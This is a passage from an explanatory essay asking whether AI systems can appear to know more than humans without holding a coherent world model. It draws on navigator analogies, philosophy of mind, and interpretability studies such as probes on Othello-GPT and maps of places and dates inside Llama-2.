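# Could advanced AI seem to know more than any human without having a coherent model of the world?

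## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer some questions that human experts had failed to answer for generations, and researchers disagree about how the systems do it. A system might hold a *world model*, which is internal information about the state of some part of the world and how that state changes. The system can use this information to predict the results of actions. The *state* is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The system might instead hold a *patchwork of rules*, many separate rules of thumb that each give good answers in some situations but do not form one consistent picture. Or it might get much of what it needs from outside programs. The example of three people guiding a taxi through a city shows how these possibilities differ and why the difference is hard to see.

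### Three navigators

Three navigators all give perfect directions. Each sits beside a driver and calls out the turns while a passenger rides in the back. The map-holder knows the street plan and works out a route for every trip. The memoriser has never seen the plan but has learned thousands of rules by heart, such as "at this corner, if bound for the station, turn left". The caller knows nothing about the city, but phones a route service through an earpiece at every corner and repeats the reply.

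Suppose the city is a ten-by-ten grid, with 100 corners and 180 blocks of street between them. The map-holder has to remember the 180 blocks. The memoriser needs a rule for each corner paired with each of the 99 possible destinations, which comes to 9,900 rules. Each rule gives the turn to take at a corner to reach a destination, but not where that turn leads, so the memoriser finds that out only when the taxi gets there. Only the map-holder has a world model of the streets, because the map shows which corner each turn leads to. The map-holder can therefore trace a route mentally before anyone drives it.

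The passenger hears the same turns from each navigator. Even someone who took all 9,900 possible trips with each of them would have no reason to think that one had a map and another did not.

The distinction between being right and having knowledge is an old one. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never been there but has a right opinion about the way, and concludes that the second man is just as good a guide. Meno objects that opinion will sometimes be wrong. Socrates answers that a man whose opinion is always right will always be right. He says knowledge is more lasting, because true opinions run away until someone ties them down "with causal reasoning" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation).

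A closed street might reveal the difference between the navigators. The map-holder crosses out one block and finds another route. The memoriser's rule still leads to the barrier, and if the driver tries a side street, the rule for the next corner may well send the taxi back again. If the service has been told about the closure, the caller does better than the map-holder, who learns of it only on arrival. A dead phone stops only the caller. If the passenger asks for the straight-line distance from the station to the hospital, the map-holder can work it out and the caller can ask, but the memoriser has no rule for it.

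None of this is conclusive, because a memoriser could also learn rules for closures. At most about 1.8 million extra rules would cover every case in which a single block is shut. No person would learn that many, but a computer could store them easily, and the passenger would then need a test with two streets closed.

Psychologists give people very similar tests. *Patterns of preserved and impaired spatial memory in a case of developmental amnesia* (Rosenbaum, Cassidy and Herdman, 2015) reports tests of H.C., a 22-year-old woman whose brain's memory system had not developed normally, on her own neighbourhood and the nearby downtown. She judged distances and directions between landmarks about as well as healthy people who knew the area, and her routes were accurate but inefficient. However, her sketch maps held 54 details, against the comparison group's average of 151, and when the direct way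 was blocked she found the best detour 60% of the time, against their 76%. The detour result is weak evidence, because the comparison group was tiny and the gap became statistically significant only after the researchers removed an outlier from that group. Still, the distance question, which should reveal a missing map, showed no problem here.

A test that reveals a mediocre navigator's lack of a coherent map may be useless on an excellent navigator. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* separates knowledge of routes, a series of places with a turn attached to each, from map-like knowledge of where everything lies. Between them it puts a "graph", a network of places and the paths that join them. People can add lengths and angles to this network as they get to know a town. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* points out that these labels could in theory become so accurate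 that people could point towards an unseen place as well as they would with a true map. A pointing test would then no longer show which of the two they had.

### The small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave a classic description of what the map-holder does when trying out a route in thought. He proposed that thought predicts events by running a model of them. To find out whether a bridge will bear a train without risking a collapse, an engineer describes the bridge in words or numbers, reasons from those to other words or numbers, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik supposed that animals and people carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of their own possible actions, so they can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

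Craik defined a model as a physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the thing it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but reproduces the height of the tide by adding together oscillations of different frequencies. He also thought that every model must break down somewhere, because it is a different object from the one it stands for. A world model can therefore be real and useful even if it is narrow, like Kelvin's machine, or wrong in some cases.

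Others, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, have denied that an intelligent system needs a model of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his slogan that "the world is its own best model".

### Language models, training and tools

The systems now in dispute are mostly *neural networks*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength, called *weights*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, when the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Because nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, the engineers who build a network have no blueprint that shows whether it has a coherent model of the world.

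A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over a very large body of text. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

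Predicting text can call for quite different kinds of knowledge, depending on what comes before what. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the point in terms of conditional probabilities. Where a text gives a situation, then an action, then the outcome, a good prediction of the outcome requires

P(next state | state, action),

which is what the map-holder has. Where the action follows directly on the situation and the goal, the model needs only

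P(action | state, goal),

and the memoriser's rules supply that. One training method can teach both. But the penalty depends only on the probabilities that come out, and anything that improves them will do, whether it is a remembered phrase, a rule of thumb or a working model.

A network sometimes learns a poor substitute for what its makers wanted it to learn. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions. In the training photographs, lesions with a ruler beside them were more often malignant, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It performed well on photographs like the ones it was trained on.

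The disagreement is mainly about how much of a large language model's success comes from using many shortcuts of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, argues that a network which learns to predict the next word across many texts is learning a world model, because text is a projection of the world. Mitchell reports that others attribute the success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. By 2025 Quanta Magazine was siding with the doubters, partly because of a study in which a model gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a coherent map of its streets.

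After pre-training, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a *verifier*, a tool such as a proof checker or test suite that checks whether a proposed answer is right. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. With this training, a model can go well beyond imitating its training text and find methods that no one had written down. But the basic difficulty remains, because a reward for right answers doesn't depend on how the model reached them.

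Developers also connect models to tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI *agent* as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a language model connected to software that passes its requests to a web browser, a calculator, a database or another program. The model repeatedly sends a query, processes the result and selects the next step. This cycle, which the caller with the earpiece also follows, is called a *tool loop*.

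Tools make it harder to say what "the AI" refers to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system that developers build around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with web access and other parts. In the same way, the caller and the route service together know the city, in some sense, although the caller alone does not.

### Superhuman knowledge

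*Superhuman knowledge* is the ability to give right answers in some field more reliably than any human expert. This definition includes no assumption about how the answers come about, because people often infer "it understands" from "it is always right", and whether that inference is sound is in dispute.

Mathematics shows how far apart apparent superhuman knowledge and a coherent model of the world can be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Within about a day, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct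 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The theorem is true, but hardly anyone can explain why. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain a beautiful idea or a very long series of small ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, judges that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell so far.

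One theorem is not enough to show reliability across a field, and mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The other results around the theorem are better evidence, including 706 that OpenAI released at once in October. Williams also suggests that this skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. That would still fit the definition, which applies field by field.

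### Three separate questions

Part of the question is what these systems contain. Researchers can investigate this by searching a network's internal activity for something that functions as a street plan.

Whether competence requires a world model is a separate question. Perhaps a system needs something like an internal map to answer well across enough situations, including when streets are closed. Or perhaps enough rules would do, or a good enough phone line. Looking inside one network cannot settle this, because another network might achieve the same competence in a different way.

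The question also concerns what people would see in each case. The passenger who closes a street to test the navigator has to know the city well enough to recognise a good detour. In a field where the AI outperforms every expert, there may be nobody who knows enough to recognise a good answer.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A perfect navigator could need a map, while the systems people use fall short of perfection and work without one. A system could also have an excellent map that no passenger ever found a way to detect.

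Real systems may also mix all three designs, as people do. Krukar, Navas Medrano and Schwering (2023) note in *Route effects in city-based survey knowledge estimates* that people's knowledge of a city's layout is distorted, and that "cognitive collage" has been proposed as a better name for it than "cognitive map". H.C. finds her way around her home town from memory and relies on a satellite navigator everywhere else. An AI agent might likewise have a sound model of one subject, a collection of rules for another and a search engine for the rest, in which case testing it on one subject would reveal little about how it handles the others.

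## What counts as an accurate and integrated world model

Before looking for a world model in a network, researchers have to decide what would count as one. The term has no precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out. Researchers use it for at least three things: a record of the current state, a model of how actions change that state, and a model of the causes behind the changes. These differ even in a very small world.

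### A token on five squares

A token sits on one of five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5. On command, a motor pushes it one square to the left or right, and a wall at each end stops it from going further. One time in ten the motor misfires and the token stays where it is.

A *state record* holds only the token's position. A system with such a record can determine that the token is on square 3, but not where a push to the right would move it.

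A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, P(next state | state, action), as the map-holder's street plan did. In this game, a push to the right from square 3 moves the token to square 4 with probability P(4 | 3, right) = 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability P(3 | 3, right) = 0.1. Ten cases, one for each combination of square and command, cover the whole game. A system can plan by chaining these cases. For example, two pushes to the right take the token from square 3 to square 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

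A *causal model* also represents what produces the changes, so it can be used to answer questions about an altered world. Suppose a wall goes up between squares 3 and 4. The ten cases don't show which numbers to change. A causal model contains the rule that a push moves the token one square unless the motor misfires or a wall is in the way, so adding the wall changes two cases, a push to the right from square 3 and a push to the left from square 4.

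It can also answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose the token was on square 3, the command was "right", and the token didn't move. Would it have moved if the command had been "left"? If one motor drives the token in both directions, that motor was misfiring, so the token wouldn't have moved. If each direction has its own motor, the token probably would have moved. Both machines have the same transition probabilities, so a system could predict the game as well as possible and still be unable to answer the question.

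Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, similarly ranks models by the questions they can answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* illustrates his ranking with the solar system. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

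The state doesn't have to be physical. Andreas's talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024) treats each sentence of a story as an update to a state, much like a push on the token. If Janet has a toy top and the next sentence is "she gave it to him", then Jack has the top and Janet no longer does, although the story never states this. In an older test, the language model GPT-3 continued a story in which Penny objects to buying Jack a top because he already has one. GPT-3 had her add that he will get a top.

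Which of the three things to call a "world model" is partly a matter of choice. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a model of how the environment changes and how those changes depend on actions, so a state record alone would not qualify. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only a state record and leave actions to later work. Someone who reads that a network "has a world model" therefore needs to check which definition the researchers used.

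Li and colleagues do make their weaker requirement precise. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let *w* be the real living room, α(*w*) the camera's picture of it, *f* the part of the network that turns the picture into internal activity, and φ(*w*) the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a record of that place if a simple function *g* can read it off the activity:

*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

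The function must be simple, because a complicated one could work out the position by itself. The network has *learned* the record only if an equally simple function can't read the position directly from the picture. In practice, *g* is usually a *probe*, a small program that researchers train to read a given fact from a network's internal activity.

### Accuracy, coherence, integration and use

A world model is *accurate* if it matches reality and *coherent* if it contains no contradictions. It is *integrated* if many tasks draw on the same information, and *used* if that information affects what the system does. A world model can be strong on any of these properties and weak on another.

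Earth-centred astronomy was coherent but false. In this model, each planet moved on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved on a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers used it for centuries to predict where planets would appear in the sky, and the predictions were accurate enough to be useful even though the planets orbit the Sun. An AI system could likewise make good predictions from a coherent model that is mistaken about how the world works.

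The opposite case is a road atlas that gives thousands of correct distances but puts the same two towns 40 kilometres apart on one page and 45 on another. It is almost entirely accurate but incoherent. A perfectly accurate atlas would also be coherent, because contradictory statements can't both be true. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a carefully written novel may contain no contradictions and still be fiction. For a system that assigns probabilities, coherence means obeying the laws of probability. A system that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.3 to "Paris is not in France" is incoherent, because the two numbers should add up to 1.

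Integration is easiest to see when something changes. Suppose a hospital's ward and pharmacy keep separate, correct lists of patients' allergies. The information is accurate and coherent but not integrated. When a nurse adds a patient's penicillin allergy to the ward's list, the pharmacy goes on dispensing penicillin to that patient. If the ward and pharmacy shared one list, both would get the correction, but both would also get any mistake, so integration doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

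Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Li and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. In 2017 its makers found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed the unit at one value, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive text. This showed that the network was using the information. The test doesn't establish accuracy, because a network can also use information that is wrong.

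*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes similar tests for whether something inside a language model works like a belief. The tests are accuracy, coherence, use and "uniformity", which means one method of reading the network works across different subjects. Uniformity is not quite integration, because a network could store facts in the same format in many separate places.

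Herrmann and Levinstein also show why a single test isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a network's activity whether a statement was true, with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that coincided with truth in the original statements. Testing for coherence alone isn't enough either, because the property "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy researchers' coherence tests about as well as "this is true".

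### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. A huge team of programmers first lists every conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge's second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

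Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his play is no evidence that he is good at chess.

If such a machine is possible even in principle, good conversation can't prove that a system thinks. One would have to know how it produces its replies. The same goes for world models. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict the board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and they see no point in calling this a model of the game. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

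Nobody could build the machine as Block first describes it. He considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument needs only a logical possibility, because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is a good reply to a philosopher who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it is much less useful for working out what an actual computer is doing, because actual computers have limited storage.

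The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion. One could therefore define intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies while avoiding such an explosion. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition then depends on what happens inside the machine. He adds that human brains may only postpone the explosion, and that a smaller table combined with a "bag of tricks" might postpone it long enough to converse as well as most people do.

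The five-square example shows how much storage a system can save by compressing. Suppose the motor never misfires and the system must tell where the token is after 20 commands. A table like Block's needs an entry for each combination of starting square and command sequence, which is 5 × 2²⁰, or 5,242,880 entries. A transition model needs ten entries and a record of the current square. It could also be stored as a table, but it is a world model because its entries depend on the state, so every sequence of commands that leads to square 3 continues from the same place.

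Real language models have to compress. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that these models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that isn't in their training data. So they are not literally Block's machine. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with limited computing resources.

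However, rules of thumb also compress information. The rule "After two pushes to the right, the token is on square 4 or 5" takes up one line and fails only when the token started from square 1. The limit on storage excludes Block's full table but still allows a patchwork of such rules. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* links learning world models to a bias towards simple solutions, but finds that the training tasks and the network's design matter too.

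### A thermostat and an unused simulator

An ordinary thermostat uses a state record. A metal strip bends as the room cools, and the bend switches on the heating. The record may be accurate, but it can't be incoherent, because it holds only one fact and only one task uses it. Nothing in the device predicts how the room will respond to heating, so it has no transition model. A more advanced thermostat might have measured that the house takes 20 minutes to warm by one degree. If it uses that measurement to switch the heating on at 6:20 and gain two degrees by 7:00, it has a tiny world model.

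A physics simulator that nobody consults has the opposite problem. According to *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, physics engines track a set of objects with their locations, properties and motions. An engineering firm might own one that contains an accurate and coherent causal model of a bridge. But if the engineers design the bridge by rules of thumb, the simulator doesn't help explain why the bridge stands up.

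This can happen within a single network. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose internal activity has two parts. One part contains a world model, but the network computes its output entirely from the other. A probe would find the world model, but we would learn nothing from this about how the network gets its answers.

### Whether a world model is enough for understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, draw on three cases from philosophy to argue that a system could have a world model and still lack human-like understanding. They use "world model" to mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't claim that AI can't understand.

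Their first case is a computer made of dominoes, imagined by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The dominoes spring back up after they fall, so signals can travel around the network repeatedly. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips the first. One stretch of dominoes falls if the network finds a divisor, and another falls if it finds none. In this test, a certain domino in the "divisor" stretch never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by saying that its neighbours never fell, but a better explanation is that 641 is prime.

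Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each step is valid. Gupta and Pruthi's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof uses all the triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) that satisfy *x*² + 4*yz* = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A peculiar formula pairs the last two and leaves (1, 1, 3) unpaired, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping *y* and *z* also pairs triples, and since the number is odd, at least one must be left over. That triple is (3, 1, 1), in which *y* and *z* are equal, so 13 = 3² + 2². The same steps work for every such prime, and a reader can check them all without understanding why anyone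 would think of that formula.

The third case comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. Popper thought that this person would not understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

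An obvious reply is that a world model could include richer states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can contain anything, no evidence could count against the claim that understanding is a matter of world models. One reviewer of the paper found this circular, because Gupta and Pruthi had defined world models narrowly and then shown that the narrow version was not enough. They responded that they had used the level of detail of earlier research, and that a theory with no fixed level is too vague to test.

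The objection seems weaker for the dominoes than its proponents suggest. A system that represents primality can predict what the machine will do with 643 dominoes without tracking each fall, because 643 is also prime. Researchers could test whether a system does this by naming primality in advance, looking for it with a simple probe, and checking whether changing it changes the system's predictions. The Bohr case is different because the history of a scientific problem is not part of an atom's state, but a model that covered physicists as well as atoms could include that history. The objection therefore counts more against narrow world models than against broad, integrated ones.

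### What the dispute is about

Millière and Buckner trace much of the disagreement about language models to unstated assumptions. They hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose something in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. It might be a fly detector that makes mistakes, or a fly-or-bee detector that never does. Which it is depends on what evolution selected the detector to do. In a language model, training would play evolution's role. Calling a model accurate therefore assumes some view of what its contents are supposed to match.

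Their minimal definition of a world model requires that relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among things in the world, and that the system's success depend on this. For the five squares, the internal states for squares 3 and 4 might be close together and those for 1 and 5 far apart. Networks trained on the board game Othello appear to meet this standard. It is more controversial whether language models trained on ordinary text meet it for the real world.

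Some researchers have stricter requirements, such as that the model be coherent across its whole subject, or that the system can run it "offline" to try out possible futures. Millière and Buckner doubt that the Othello network meets the first requirement and find it unclear whether it meets the second. Researchers who accept all the same experimental results could therefore still disagree about whether the network has a world model.

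They also warn that a system's training goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Some sceptics overlook this when they argue that a language model only predicts words, on the grounds that its makers trained it to do so.

### People's models are imperfect too

If a world model had to be free of contradictions, people might not have one either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent but think they are coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful. They propose judging language models by the same standard. People's "cognitive collage" of their own cities fits this view.

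Reasoning is uneven as well. In a classic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7. As Millière and Buckner report, people find this kind of puzzle easier when it is about catching under-age drinkers, although the logic is the same. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. Language models show the same pattern on both kinds of task.

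Some writers conclude that critics hold AI to a standard people don't meet. The blog post *Do Humans Really Have World Models?* argues that people with little training in a subject such as physics have faulty models of it. Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that most people deeply misunderstand how their own minds work, which distorts their comparisons with AI.

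They are right not to require perfection, because a few contradictions don't show that a system has no world model. But the comparison doesn't show that AI systems have models as good as people's. A person and a network can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a network could be far less coherent than people even on subjects where its individual answers are better. To compare them fairly, one would have to measure how often each contradicts itself on a given subject, and whether correcting one answer also corrects related ones.

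## What researchers find inside networks

Researchers can look for a world model directly, because they can record every number a network computes while it processes an input. They can also change some of those numbers partway through and let the computation continue. But the numbers are not labelled, so researchers first have to find out which ones represent which facts.

### Reading a fact with a probe

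A network's activity after each layer is a list of numbers, about 500 in a small network and several thousand in a large one. To build a probe, researchers run the network on thousands of inputs for which they already know some fact, such as where a token sits on a row of five squares. They save the activity and the right answer for each input. A training algorithm then searches for a formula that computes the answer from the activity, and the researchers test the formula on inputs that weren't used in the search.

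Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, *a* and *b*. With the token on square 1 they are (3, 1), on square 3 they are (9, 3), and on square 4 they are (8, 0). Neither number tracks the position by itself, since both are higher for square 3 than for square 4. But the formula (*a* − *b*)/2 gives 1, 3 and 4. This is a *linear* probe, because it only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. A *nonlinear* probe is a small neural network that can detect more complicated relationships.

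Researchers trust linear probes more than nonlinear ones, because a powerful nonlinear probe might compute the fact itself instead of finding it in the network. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell gives the example of a probe that reconstructs a game board from a stored list of moves. Researchers also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison, because even random activity preserves some information about the input.

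Even a linear probe can find information that the network never uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

### Testing for use with an edit

Researchers can test whether the network uses the fact by editing its activity, as they did with the network trained on Amazon reviews. In the example above, the token is on square 3 and the activity is (9, 3). Adding 2 to *a* gives (11, 3), which the probe reads as square 4. The researchers then let the remaining layers run and check which square the network predicts the token will reach after a push to the right. If it predicts square 5, it was using the position they edited. If it still predicts square 4, the probe had found only a record of the position that the network doesn't use.

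With a longer list of numbers, the edit is

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*,

where *x* is the activity, *v* is the direction that the probe associates with the new fact, and α is the strength of the push. Another method, called *activation patching*, copies part of the activity from a run on a different input. A large enough disturbance will change almost any output, so a change alone proves little. The output has to change to the particular answer that fits the edited fact.

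### A network that learned Othello

The best-known use of these methods began with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc flips to the player's colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but working out the discs' colours requires tracking every flip.

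In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, with no rules and no picture of a board. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

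Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on a random network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a random network.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the model's activity in small steps until the probe classified one disc as having changed colour. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as an error each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the model could not have memorised those boards from legal games.

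Mitchell was still unimpressed because the probes were nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed her mind with *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong fact. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether the disc is black. If a positive number means "mine" and a negative number means "yours", a black disc is positive on Black's turns and negative on White's, so no fixed weight can turn the number into "black".

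When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer. Editing also became simpler, because adding one fixed direction to the activity at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner. The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove these findings.

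This history also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the network. The researchers had looked for black and white because people see the board that way.

The board record doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. By then the board is filling up and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet editing the board record changed the predictions even late in the game. The network may use the simple rules for a first prediction and the board record to refine it, or it may run several methods in parallel.

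### The rules behind the board

Neither study explained how the network works out the board. In 2024 a group of student researchers examined individual neurons, the units that make up the network, and found what looked like many local rules. In Mitchell's example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies only to those squares, so the same situation one row down needs another rule. The rule is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it.

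The students found a similar arrangement in how Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the students found a neuron that fired almost exactly when that pattern, or another that allowed the same move, was on the board. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT relies on many independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact method.

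The network's design may be one reason for this. A person would keep track of the game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do that, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to compute the current board. Applying many rules in parallel may therefore suit such a network better than applying one rule 60 times.

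Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the network has an accurate record of the board and uses it. The disagreement is about whether a record built this way counts as a world model. Mitchell likens the network's clumsy mechanism to the epicycles of Earth-centred astronomy, and doubts that the network could easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board. Vafa and colleagues raised a related doubt in 2025, when they tested what such networks carry over to new tasks.

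A network can therefore have both a world model and a patchwork of rules. Othello-GPT seems to have both, because a patchwork of rules produces the record of the board state that its predictions depend on. Its predictions don't show whether it also has a transition model, because predicting which moves are legal now doesn't require working out what the board would look like after them.

### Maps of places and dates

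Othello-GPT learned one small world with fixed rules, whereas text from the internet describes a much larger world far less systematically. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a geographic map inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activity at the end of its name. They also tested places within the United States and New York City, and three kinds of dates.

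A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the probes for location scored 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City, so the model's map was fairly good for continents but poor for neighbourhoods. The probes for dates scored 0.84 for the deaths of historical figures, 0.89 for the release of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for news headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

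Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies from its own training data, and the map would be in the probe rather than the model. Such a probe would put Kyoto and Osaka at the same point in the middle of Japan.

To test this, they left one country's places out of the probes' training and then tested the probes on that country. For each place, they calculated what fraction of the other places the probe had put closer to the true location than the place itself. The average was about 7% when training included the country and 16% when it didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model stores something like coordinates,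 because a hierarchy of overlapping regions might produce the same result.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that responded to location for cities, natural features and buildings alike. This is better evidence that the map is in the model itself, since nobody had trained those neurons on coordinates. But a static map like this could only help answer where a place is, not what would happen there after some event. They suggest that such maps could be ingredients of a fuller causal model, but say they haven't shown this.

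### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a model has learned a compact method, because we already know one. Children learn to work through the digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, and the same few steps handle numbers of any length.

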